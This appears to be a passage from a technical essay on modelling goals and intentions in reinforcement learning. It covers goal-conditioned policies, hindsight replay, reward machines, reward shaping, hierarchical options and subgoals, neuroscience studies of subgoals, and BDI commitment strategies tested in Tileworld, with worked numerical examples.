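A modeller can also leave the environment unchanged and give the goal to the agent as an input. In a goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability of each action depends on the state $s$ and the current goal $g$. The values also depend on the goal, so the agent learns $Q(s,a,g)$. Each goal has its own reward, for instance 1 when the agent reaches a state that satisfies $g$ and 0 before that. The goal can be an exact state or a property that many states share, such as "somewhere on the table". Goals of the second kind allow for the vagueness that Anscombe noticed in ordinary intentions.

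On the line, one learner can now serve both cafés. With a reward of 1 for reaching the current goal and a discount factor of 0.9, it learns these values:

| Cell | Goal A: left | Goal A: right | Goal B: left | Goal B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.729 | 0.9 |

The tie in cell 4 is gone. An agent with goal A steps left, and if the wind blows it back from cell 3, it steps left again. This apparent persistence, which the plain agent lacked, depends entirely on $g$ staying the same. In training, the programmer usually picks a goal at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. The table contains no information about why the agent has goal A or when it should give A up.

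A neural network can apply what it learns about one goal to similar goals. According to *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023), this depends on how the designer encodes the goals, because the network can only generalise between goals whose encodings are close.

Combining goals is harder. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a rat that knows the best route to a large cheese and a small blue one, and the best route to the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may take it straight to the large cheese, past both small ones. To get all three cheeses, the rat has to combine the goals first and then plan. Similarly, averaging "left for A" and "right for B" in cell 4 makes the agent choose left or right at random, which is a poor way to visit both cafés.

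### Learning from a missed target

An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal learns nothing from the reward until it first succeeds. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of the same name that gets round this by treating a failure to reach one goal as a success at reaching another. The paper's example is a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net but would have been a good one if the net had been further to the right.

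Suppose the agent on the line is still acting almost at random and, with goal B, wanders from cell 4 through cells 3 and 2 to cell 1. Every reward in its record of the episode is 0. The algorithm stores this record, then stores a copy in which the goal is A. In the copy, the last step earns 1, so with a learning rate of 0.5, the value of stepping left in cell 2 with goal A rises from 0 to 0.5. The method is sound because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. It also needs a learning algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for a different goal.

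Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried hindsight replay on strings of bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular string. A standard deep learning algorithm could solve strings of at most 13 bits, and with hindsight replay it solved strings of 50. They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box into the air. Without hindsight replay, the arm learned none of these tasks. The best version, which replayed each step with goals that the arm reached later in the same episode, learned all three almost perfectly. Training on many goals was also faster than training on one, even when only one mattered.

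Relabelling helps an agent learn, but the new goals are a poor guide to what the agent was trying to do. Anscombe's shopper makes a mistake if his basket does not match his list. Hindsight replay changes the list to match the basket by replacing the agent's original goal with the outcome it reached. A modeller who inferred goals from the relabelled records would therefore conclude that the agent never failed.

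### Formulas and reward machines

If the state records only the agent's position, linear temporal logic can express "fetch your cup, then go to A", but a target state or a Markov reward cannot. Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, and its formulas can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". However, a history either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so a single formula cannot rank three cafés as good, better and best when the agent is certain to reach whichever it chooses, though three different rewards can. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that linear temporal logic and Markov reward can each express some rankings that the other cannot. Temporal logic, for example, can express the woman's ranking of her meals, but Markov reward cannot.

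Reward machines combine memory with numerical rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states when certain events occur, and a rule for the reward. A separate labelling function identifies which events have just occurred. In the paper's main example, a robot is rewarded for bringing coffee to an office. The machine stays in its first state until the robot has coffee, then moves to a second state, in which the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the office. If the robot steps on a decoration, the task ends without reward.

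On the line, suppose that A fills only customers' own cups and that the agent's cup is in cell 5. The machine has one state for "no cup" and another for "cup", and the agent learns a value for each pair of cell and machine state. In cell 4, the best move is right if the agent doesn't have the cup, worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$, and left if it does, worth 0.81. The reward depends on history when the state is only the cell, but it is Markov when the state is the pair. A machine that stores the last meal solves the woman's problem in the same way.

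The extra memory multiplies the number of situations the agent must learn about, in this example from 7 to 14. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the experience needed by working out, after each real step, what the machine would have done in each of its other states. If the agent enters A without its cup, it also learns that arriving with the cup would have earned a reward of 1. Like hindsight replay, this method uses behaviour that had another purpose. It outperformed ordinary learning in all their experiments but needed more computation per step. On one task, a simulated cheetah learned to run about nine laps between two points, whereas the ordinary learner did no better than chance after 30 million steps. A variant that learned a separate routine, or option, for each move between machine states was often faster at first but tended to settle on worse solutions, such as a cheetah that ran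 at full speed to each turning point and overshot.

A reward machine can count only up to a limit set by its number of states. Its outputs are also fixed numbers, though *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) allows random rewards. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also allows a machine to have a rejecting state for unrecoverable failures. This is useful for modelling intention, because an agent that has reached such a state has good reason to drop its goal.

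Someone still has to write the machine and the labelling function. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the machine and a model that interprets images to do the labelling. The language model's machine was equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 runs. The researchers then trained agents using expert-written machines and the image model's labels. On a grid where the agent had to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order, it succeeded every time, compared with 31 per cent of the time when the image model scored progress on the whole task and 14 per cent when it judged only whether the task was complete. Labelling errors can greatly reduce success, though. A robot that had to close and lock a drawer and a window succeeded 53 per cent of the time with the image model's labels and 97 per cent with perfect labels, because the image model was bad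 at recognising when the drawer and window were closed.

Parac and colleagues estimate progress towards a combined condition by taking the larger of its parts' values for "or" and the smaller for "and". In cell 4 on the line, this correctly gives 0.81 for "at A or at B", but it also gives 0.81 for "at A and at B", although no cell is both A and B. They found that the rule for "and" could overestimate progress and mislead the learner. The rule also fails to meet Bratman's demand for consistency, since two goals can each be achievable when no plan achieves both.

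### Goals as programs

A program can do everything a reward machine does, and can also keep tallies, compare them and call other programs. For example, it could award a point for each day on which the agent has visited A exactly as often as B, however many visits that is. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Guy Davidson and colleagues asked people to invent scored single-player games. They translated the games into programs that combine simple operations, put conditions on their order and compute a score from a record of play. They also built a model that writes new games. Human judges could not tell the model's games from people's when the model's games came from regions of program space that the human examples already occupied. This supports using programs to describe the goals people invent, though less so for goals unlike any in the collection.

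A program allows freedom in specifying the goal, but it gives a learner no general help. Bellman's equation applies only if the state contains everything the program will use later, so a program that keeps a count with no upper limit requires infinitely many states.

### Paying for progress

When the goal is far off, a designer may add a reward for getting closer. Suppose the agent is heading for A and receives an extra 0.3 each time it enters cell 3. Walking straight to A from cell 4 is now worth $0.3 + 0.81 = 1.11$. Stepping back and forth between cells 4 and 3 earns 0.3 on every other step. That is worth $0.3/(1 - 0.81) \approx 1.58$, so the best policy never reaches the café.

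Abel and Ho describe the same trap for a runner training for a marathon who rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. Her best policy is to slow down and speed up again for ever. She also has to penalise herself for slipping back, and by the right amount. Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out that amount in 1999. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to each step the reward

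$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let $\Phi$ be 1/3 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. Entering cell 3 gives a bonus of $0.9 \times 1/3 = 0.3$ as before, but leaving it now gives a penalty of 1/3. The penalty comes a step later, so it is discounted to 0.3 at the time of entry and cancels the bonus exactly. Looping gives no net reward, and the walk to A is worth 0.81 again. This works for any potential that is zero when the task ends. Over a whole episode, each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels the $-\Phi(s)$ of the next step, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

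Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it. A good potential rises along the best route, and Aubret and colleagues point out that finding the shortest path to the goal is often the problem the agent was meant to solve. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried rewards based on the distance between object and target, and the robot arm failed every task. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, because clumsy pushes reduced its reward.

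Shaped rewards can also mislead an observer about the agent's desires. Toro Icarte and colleagues computed potentials automatically from the reward machine for the coffee task, and their shaping gives the robot a reward of 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration. The robot's best policy is still to avoid the decorations, but an observer who looked at individual rewards might think it liked breaking them.

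### Form, meaning and what the agent notices

Abel and Ho explain such cases by separating the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists separate syntax from semantics. In reinforcement learning, the form is the reward function and the rules for adding up rewards, and the meaning is the resulting preference between policies. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Doubling every reward or adding a potential changes the form but not the meaning. The theorems about reward concern which meanings a given form can express, but how hard it is to learn depends on the form. For people, too, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" are nearly the same goal, but the second is easier to plan for because thinking of one dish to cook is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

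This notion of meaning is too coarse for intentions. If the door of A always rings a bell, an agent that wants the coffee and one that wants to ring the bell would rank every policy on the line the same way. Anscombe would still say they have different intentions, because they would answer "Why?" differently.

All these approaches take the states as given and then add a goal. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that the goal comes first and determines which experiences an agent treats as the same. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher from around the seventh century, who held that we class different objects as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking. In their example, someone who only wants to get to the park can treat every route there as equivalent. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish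 the routes that pass her café from those that don't.

Formally, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that rank equally form one "telic state". Each policy produces a distribution, so an agent learns by changing its policy until the distribution comes close to a desired telic state. Amir and colleagues predict that such an agent would be quicker than a standard learner at tasks like visiting several places in order within time limits, because its goal already specifies what to remember. But they assume that the agent starts with a detailed representation of the goal, which is much of what a standard learner has to discover. They cite findings that maps in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, change with an animal's goals, but they call their own predictions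 about the brain speculative.

Grouping experiences by how good they are also leaves out information that the agent needs to act. To someone who wants coffee from either café, cells 3 and 5 are both worth 0.9, but she has to turn left in one and right in the other.

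## Dividing a goal into subgoals

A traveller can decide to go to Leeds before thinking about the stages the trip requires, which are getting to the station and catching a train. A policy that picks one step at a time cannot represent these stages. Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds them by letting the agent choose a longer course of action, such as "get to the station", which then determines the individual steps.

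### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call an extended course of action an option. It has three parts:

- an initiation set $I$, the states in which the agent can start the option;
- a policy $\pi$, which picks the actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition $\beta(s)$, the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$.

An option for opening a door, for example, can start wherever there is a door. The agent follows the option's policy to reach for the knob and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the agent can compare a single action with a long routine.

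Because an option contains a policy, an agent following it can respond to unexpected events. If the wind blows the agent back once on its way from cell 4 to café A, the fixed sequence "left, left, left" won't get it there, but an option that steps left until the agent reaches A still will. The running option also determines which way the agent steps in cell 4, as the goal does in a goal-conditioned policy.

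To find an option's value, suppose that the agent starts option $o$ in state $s$ and that the option stops $k$ steps later in state $s'$. The discounted sum of rewards splits at that point:

$$G = \bigl(r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k\bigr) + \gamma^k \bigl(r_{k+1} + \gamma r_{k+2} + \cdots\bigr).$$

The second bracket is what the agent collects from $s'$ onwards, and its average is $V(s')$. Averaging over all the ways the option might turn out gives

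$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V(s')\bigr].$$

If the agent always picks the best option next, $V(s')$ is the highest $Q(s',o')$ among the options available in $s'$. The factor $\gamma^k$ accounts for the time the option takes. When every option lasts one step, $k$ is 1 and the equation reduces to Bellman's.

### A doorway and an exit

An agent stands four steps from a doorway, and the exit is five steps beyond it. The only reward is 1, for reaching the exit, and the discount factor is 0.9. The reward comes on the ninth step, so the route is worth $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$.

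Now give the agent two options, "go to the doorway" and "go from the doorway to the exit". The second earns its reward on its fifth step, so the doorway is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$. The first takes four steps and earns nothing on the way, so starting it is worth

$$0 + 0.9^4 \times 0.656 \approx 0.43.$$

The value is the same, but the agent makes two decisions instead of nine.

The equation also works when an option's duration varies. If a crowd slows the agent half the time, so that reaching the doorway takes either four steps or six, the average of $\gamma^k$ is $(0.656 + 0.531)/2 \approx 0.594$ and the route is worth 0.390. Using the average duration of five steps would give 0.387, which is slightly too low.

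Fewer decisions can make learning faster. Suppose that an agent always walks the same nine-step route, all stored values start at 0, and the agent updates a choice's value only after that choice has finished. If it chooses each step separately, the first success raises only the last step's value, and the first step's value doesn't rise until the ninth trip. If the route is instead divided into two options, the first option's value rises on the second trip.

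Sutton and colleagues found a similar advantage in planning. They used a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, in which a third of the agent's moves went in the wrong direction, and gave the agent options for walking to each hallway. When the goal was in a hallway, two rounds of updates using these options gave accurate values throughout the grid, while two rounds using single moves left most cells' values at zero. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent restricted to the hallway options could reach it only by chance, and did worse in the long run than an agent that could also choose single moves.

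### A manager and a worker

Instead of giving each option its own policy, a designer can use a goal-conditioned policy as the lower level and let an upper level choose its goals. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as

$$g_t \sim \pi_H(g \mid s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_L(a \mid s_t, g_t).$$

The upper policy $\pi_H$, often called the manager, chooses a subgoal $g_t$. The lower policy $\pi_L$, the worker, chooses actions to reach it. The manager learns from the reward for the whole task, while the worker often receives a reward of its own, such as

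$$r_t^{\text{int}} = -\lVert f(s_{t+1}) - g_t \rVert,$$

where $f$ converts the state into the same form as the subgoal. The closer the worker gets to the subgoal, the higher this reward.

Suppose a wall separates the agent from the exit, and the doorway is off to one side. A worker whose goal is the exit could get stuck against the wall, since walking to the doorway would at first take it further from the exit. If the manager sets the doorway as the first subgoal and the exit as the second, the worker gets closer to its current goal at every step.

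Keeping the two rewards separate also avoids a problem with shaped rewards, where an agent can earn more by collecting a bonus forever than by finishing the task. The manager has no reason to send its worker back and forth through the doorway, because the worker's reward does not count towards the manager's total and the doorway's value to the manager depends only on what lies beyond it. If someone locks the exit, that value falls to 0 and a manager with accurate values has no reason to choose the doorway, as the second test for a model of intention requires. The worker would still go to the doorway as readily as before if given that subgoal, so the means-end connection is in the manager's values rather than the worker's.

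*Int-HRL* (Penzkofer, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) describes an early form of this design, feudal learning, in which a manager rewards its sub-managers for meeting their goals even if the manager's own goal remains unmet. Without this rule, a worker that correctly reached the doorway would learn to avoid it if the manager's plan failed for some other reason.

The two levels have trouble learning at the same time. Until the worker can reach the doorway, choosing it as a subgoal fails, and the manager's records of those failures become misleading once the worker improves. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the HIRO method replaces the recorded subgoals with ones that better match what the worker did. This helps the manager learn but, like hindsight replay, it erases the record of what the agent was originally trying to do.

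### Choosing subgoals by hand or learning them

Sutton and colleagues assumed that someone supplied the subgoals. Researchers often test that assumption on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must climb ladders, get past a moving skull and fetch a key before earning any points. Penzkofer and colleagues describe an earlier system whose designers chose six subgoals for the first room: two doors, three ladders and the key. Le and colleagues later used four.

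Hand-picked subgoals are easy to interpret, but they build part of the solution into the agent, and leaving one out can make training fail. When Penzkofer and colleagues tried to reproduce Le's system, they could train it to reach the key only after adding the lower-left ladder to the list of subgoals.

Early methods for discovering subgoals looked for states that connect two otherwise separate regions, as a doorway does, or states that an agent often passes through on successful attempts but not on failures. More recent methods often reward the agent for returning to a state that it found novel. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) argues that most of these methods make the subgoal too specific because they try to recreate the whole state. For example, someone who has just balanced on a bicycle for the first time will try to recover her speed and balance,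 but she doesn't need the same weather or T-shirt.

Bagaria and colleagues' method first looks for a sudden rise in novelty, then works out which features of the scene caused it. Suppose that picking up a key raises the novelty score from 0.2 to 0.9. The algorithm restores one feature at a time to its value at a less novel moment. If restoring the key lowers the score to 0.3, but restoring the points display lowers it only to 0.88, the key caused most of the rise, so the new subgoal is "have the key", whatever the display shows. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, where features do not contribute independently, they used an approximation to Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

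The method had the best final score, averaged over five runs, in all three games it was tested on. These were *Montezuma's Revenge* and two simpler games, one about fetching a key to unlock a door and one about delivering a taxi passenger. Another version differed only in that it compared every pixel with the original scene. It beat an ordinary novelty-seeking agent in the key game but did worse than that agent in the other two, so much of the improvement came from choosing which features to ignore.

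Some of the discovered subgoals were still odd. One required the player to pick up a key with exactly one life left, and others depended on the positions of moving enemies, which the agent could not control. The agent must still find out whether a novel change is useful.

### Subgoals from eye movements

Penzkofer and colleagues took their subgoals from recordings of people playing Atari games. They made heat maps of where the players looked in each room. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the hottest areas gave 11 possible subgoals, and the researchers kept the seven that players visited. They also took the order of visits from the recordings. Players go down to the key and return largely the same way, so the seven places form a sequence of 12 subgoals.

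To check that gaze was related to what a player was trying to do, researchers trained a classifier to predict the player's subgoal from four measurements, such as how often and how long the player looked at each place. The classifier was right 72.8 per cent of the time over 20 episodes, compared with 14.3 per cent for random guessing.

Their system, Int-HRL, trains a separate network for each subgoal. It could consistently complete the first room after about 450,000 training steps, compared with the 2.3 million that Le's team had reported. Penzkofer and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier result and had to use the published number, which weakens the comparison. Int-HRL also had the correct order of subgoals from human play and read the agent's position from the game's memory, advantages that may explain some of the difference.

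The hierarchy did not help in every game. In *Hero*, a game about rescuing miners, a single network that received the current subgoal and a reward for approaching it solved the first room after 120,000 steps. It did better than separate networks, probably because each new network had to start exploring from scratch and often killed the game character with dynamite. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, none of the single networks finished the room. The method also needs rooms with a fixed layout, and a separate network for every subgoal would be impractical for the 24 rooms of the first level.

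Penzkofer and colleagues call their subgoals intentions, but people also look at things they don't intend to reach. *Hero* players spent 39.9 per cent of their time looking at the status display, which the researchers had to exclude. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the heat map highlighted the area around the skull, which players watch to avoid it. Keeping only the places that players visit removes some of these errors, but a player may pass through a place because it is on the way.

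### Options and subgoals that fail

A learner that discovers its own options may learn options that last only one step. Reward alone does not prevent this. In the doorway example, the route has the same value whether the agent divides it into nine choices, two or one. If anything unexpected can happen on the way, choosing more often is better because the agent can respond sooner.

One remedy is a deliberation cost, a small penalty that discourages options from stopping often. The last column below subtracts 0.01 for each decision, discounted to the start.

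| Division of the route | Decisions | Value | Value with deliberation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine single steps | 9 | 0.430 | 0.369 |
| To the doorway, then to the exit | 2 | 0.430 | 0.414 |
| One option all the way to the exit | 1 | 0.430 | 0.420 |

Deliberation cost makes single steps less attractive, but it makes one option that covers the whole task the most attractive. Neither this cost nor the reward gives the agent a reason to stop at the doorway. The agent would have a reason if the exit were sometimes in a different place beyond the same doorway, because it could reuse "go to the doorway" instead of learning a separate whole-task option for each exit. A modeller therefore needs to observe behaviour on several related tasks before concluding that an agent has a particular subgoal.

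*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a related failure, option collapse, in which an agent learns several options that behave almost identically. It recommends adding a deliberation cost, rewarding diversity, or basing the options on meaningful subgoals.

A manager can also choose a subgoal its worker cannot reach. If the doorway is locked, a worker rewarded according to its distance from the doorway may walk up to it and stand there. A worker rewarded only on arrival will learn nothing. Managers usually set a time limit, after which they choose again. Bagaria and colleagues also estimate the worker's chance of reaching each subgoal, discounted by how long it would take, and ignore subgoals that score below a threshold. This can rule out distant subgoals as well as impossible ones. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.9, a subgoal the worker is certain to reach in four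 steps scores 0.73, while one it is certain to reach in 40 steps scores 0.016.

### Evidence that people use subgoals

*Hierarchical principles of embodied reinforcement learning* (Eppe, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence that people tend to plan large steps before small ones. It also describes a New Caledonian crow that used a stick to pull a stone out of a tube and then used the stone to release food, although the crow had never faced that problem before.

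Choices alone cannot prove that an agent has a hierarchy, because in any Markov task an ordinary policy can produce the same choices. *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues, 2011) therefore looked for evidence in the brain. Participants used a joystick to drive a truck to a package and then deliver it to a house. On some trials, the package jumped to a new place.

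The researchers chose many of the package's new locations so that the journey from truck to package to house stayed the same length. All such points lie on an ellipse with the truck and the house at its foci, so a jump along the ellipse can move the package further from the truck without delaying the delivery. An ordinary learner should not respond to such a jump, because its expected reward is unchanged, but a learner with the subgoal of reaching the package should register a setback.

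The size of the setback is a prediction error, the difference between how good things turn out and how good the learner expected them to be. In the model, the value of the subtask is $0.9^d$, where $d$ is the number of steps to the package. Suppose that the truck is eight steps from the package and makes a move that should leave seven, but the package jumps and leaves 14. The prediction error for the subtask is

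$$0.9 \times 0.9^{14} - 0.9^8 \approx 0.206 - 0.430 = -0.224.$$

For the whole task, the remaining distance falls by one step, exactly as expected, so the prediction error is zero.

In the first experiment, the researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of nine people doing the task. Jumps that moved the package further away produced a more negative signal than jumps that left its distance unchanged (p < 0.01). This resembled a known response to disappointing outcomes. In a second experiment, which used brain scans of 30 people, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline at the front of the brain, rose with the size of the predicted setback. In a third, with 14 people, jumps that brought the package closer increased activity in the right nucleus accumbens, a region associated with reward, but not in the left.

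An ordinary learner could produce these results if people found picking up the package rewarding in itself. To test this, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues asked 22 people to choose between two packages. People strongly preferred the shorter total journey, but the distance to the package had no detectable effect on their choices (p = 0.43). They seemed to treat the package as a subgoal without being willing to lengthen the delivery to reach it sooner, which supports the separation between the manager's reward and the worker's.

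Later experiments complicated the interpretation. Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues, in *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, scanned 30 people and found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, also rose when the package moved closer. The region therefore seems to respond to the size of a surprise rather than to whether it is good or bad. A worker could use such a signal to determine how much to learn from an event, but not whether to repeat the action. The nucleus accumbens showed no response this time.

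In a second experiment with 40 people, the jumps changed both the distance to the package and the length of the whole journey. The medial prefrontal cortex responded only to changes in the whole journey. The researchers suggest that people may attend to one level at a time, though the experiment may have lacked the power to separate the two effects. The region may instead track the distance from the package to the house, which increases when the package moves closer to the truck and the total journey stays the same.

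More recently, *ACC representations of reward-driven motivation over hierarchically-organized behavior* compared brain activity during a hierarchical task with the activity of an artificial neural network with special units for goals. The match was strongest in the anterior cingulate. These studies make it plausible that people represent subgoals, but they don't show that the brain trains a separate worker for each one.

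### Dropping an option when a better one appears

So far, the agent has had to finish an option before choosing another. Suppose that after two steps towards the doorway, it finds an open side door that would let it reach the exit in three steps. Continuing would take seven more steps and is worth $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$, while using the side door is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. An agent that has to finish its option must still continue to the doorway.

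Sutton and colleagues proved that the agent can safely interrupt its option in such cases. Let $Q(s,o)$ be the value of continuing option $o$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ the value of choosing afresh with the agent's usual policy. If the agent stops whenever

$$Q(s,o) < V(s),$$

its expected reward never falls, whatever state it starts from. It rises if there is any chance that the agent will meet a state in which it interrupts. At the first interruption, the agent exchanges a lower expected return for a higher one. The same argument applies to each later interruption, so the gains can only accumulate.

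In one example, an agent had to cross an open space using seven options, each of which led straight to a landmark. The trip took 600 steps when the agent completed every option it started. When it could switch to a better option before reaching a landmark, the trip took 474 steps, with little extra computation. The shortest possible route took 425.

Interruption can help trained agents but hinder learning. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) trained agents to complete each subtask before choosing another, and after training let them choose again at every step. This raised the success rate from 49.1 to 72.1 per cent on a randomised task for a simulated ant-like robot, and by between two and four percentage points on three other robot tasks. In grid tasks, however, agents that chose again at every step from the start of training learned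 less well, apparently because they no longer explored far enough in one direction. Liu and Jing also give an example with more than two levels in which interruption lowers the expected reward, because the lower levels pursue different rewards from the level above.

These results give a designer a reason to make an agent persist while it is learning. Once the agent has accurate values, however, the interruption theorem gives it no reason to finish an option when a better one is available. An option is therefore weaker than a commitment in Bratman's sense. An agent that has to finish an option persists only because the designer has prevented it from reconsidering, while an agent that can interrupt reconsiders the option at every step, which a commitment is supposed to make unnecessary.

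An interruptible option has one advantage over the plain MDP agent on the line. If the wind blows the agent back to cell 4 while it is running "go to A", continuing and choosing afresh are both worth 0.81. The rule interrupts an option only for a strictly better alternative, so the agent keeps going to A. But even a slight improvement is enough to make it switch. If the reward at B is 1.01 instead of 1, choosing afresh is worth about 0.818 and the agent turns round.

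The theorem also assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities stay the same and that the agent's values are correct for them. Neither assumption holds for the agent that kept turning round at news of higher rewards, and interruptible options would not stop it from doing so.

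## Making an agent keep to its goal

An agent following an interruptible option drops it as soon as a slightly better one is available. A goal-conditioned policy pursues a goal only while it keeps receiving that goal as input. Neither includes a rule for when to give up a goal. AI researchers began writing such rules in the late 1980s, many of them working from Bratman's theory.

### Conditions for dropping a goal

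In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, analysed intention by spelling out when an agent may drop a goal. They called a goal with such conditions a persistent goal. In the version given by Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, an agent has a persistent goal $p$, held for a reason $q$, if

- it believes that $p$ is not yet true;
- it wants $p$ to become true at some point;
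- it goes on wanting this until it believes that $p$ is true, that $p$ never will be, or that $q$ no longer holds.

Let $p$ be "at café A" and $q$ be "I want coffee". If the wind blows the agent back to cell 4, it keeps its goal because it hasn't arrived, can still get there and still wants coffee. If it learns that A has closed for good, it drops the goal. One goal can also be the reason for another. An agent that wants cash because it is going to A drops the goal of getting cash when it gives up A, as the second test for a model of intention requires.

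Levesque and colleagues define intending an action as having a persistent goal of doing it while believing throughout that one is doing it. This rules out success by accident, but it is too strict for Davidson's example of a man who presses hard as he writes to make ten legible carbon copies, but doubts that he is succeeding. Even if all ten copies are legible, by this definition he hasn't done what he intended, because he doubted it as he pressed.

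The agent's behaviour depends heavily on $q$, which the modeller has to supply. If $q$ is only "I want coffee", the agent keeps walking to A even when B starts to give ten times as much reward. If $q$ is "A is worth at least as much as B", the agent gives up A whenever the wind leaves it closer to B than to A.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a basic state alongside belief and desire, which makes it possible to define several strengths of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal. An agent can mix these. For example, it might be open-minded about where to have coffee but single-minded about the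 route once it has chosen one.

Rao and Georgeff proved that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. The proof relies on an axiom that no agent keeps an intention for ever. If café A has closed for good, such an agent must either violate the axiom or come to believe falsely that it has arrived. Rao and Georgeff also noted that the result holds whether or not the agent ever acts on its intentions, which makes it a poor guide for an agent deciding what to do.

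### Choosing, planning and reconsidering

Programmers turned these ideas into the belief-desire-intention architecture, or BDI. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, describe its basic cycle:

1. The agent observes the world and updates its beliefs.
2. It decides whether to reconsider its intentions.
3. If so, it lists its options, chooses an intention and, if its old plan no longer suits, makes a new one.
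4. It carries out the next action in its plan and starts again.

The second step introduces commitment. An agent that always answers "yes" deliberates before every move, like the plain MDP agent. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) explained that this can go wrong because deliberation takes time, and the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions.

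In their own design, the agent therefore ignores any option that conflicts with its plans, unless a quick check marks it as important enough to consider. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, gives the example of someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a concert near Washington. The concert conflicts with the trip, so by default she would not consider it, but it may be attractive enough to make her think again. She may still decide to go to New York, but if she changes her mind, she has to revise the rest of her plan by cancelling the hotel and selling her ticket. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (2024) proposes rules for such revisions in MDPs, using a logic so expressive that no algorithm can always quickly check whether a set of statements in it is consistent.

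The quick check has to take less effort than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate. It must also sometimes be wrong, because a check that always predicted the outcome of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. Under one early rule, the agent reconsidered if a new target was worth at least $v$ points more than its current one. Cariani objects that this works only where points are what matters. Replacing points with overall desirability makes the rule general, but then the agent has to weigh distance, risk and everything else, which is the work the check was supposed to avoid. He proposes that an agent reconsider when an alternative looks good enough on some feature that the agent can assess with almost no effort. On the line, the agent could look at the reward posted for B and work out the value of going there only if that reward was unusually high.

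### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

The points rule comes from experiments in Tileworld, a simulation built to compare ways of controlling an agent's deliberation (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990, *Introducing the Tileworld*). An agent on a grid scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear. Many later studies removed the tiles, so the agent scores by walking to a hole.

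In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared agents that reconsidered their intentions at different intervals. A cautious agent reconsidered at every time step, and a bold one (Cariani prefers "stubborn") waited until it had completed its current intention. Bold agents did best in worlds that changed slowly, and cautious agents in worlds that changed very fast.

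Schut and Wooldridge used a 20 × 20 grid in which every hole was worth 10 points and lasted between 240 and 960 time steps. They varied the rate of change, the number of steps the world takes for each step of the agent, from 1 to 80. Planning took the agent 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps and measured each agent's score as a share of the highest possible score.

When planning took no time, the bold agent did better until the rate of change reached about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. Since planning used no time, the cautious agent presumably did worse in slowly changing worlds because it changed targets too readily. Increasing the planning time to four steps hurt the cautious agent most, because it replanned after every move.

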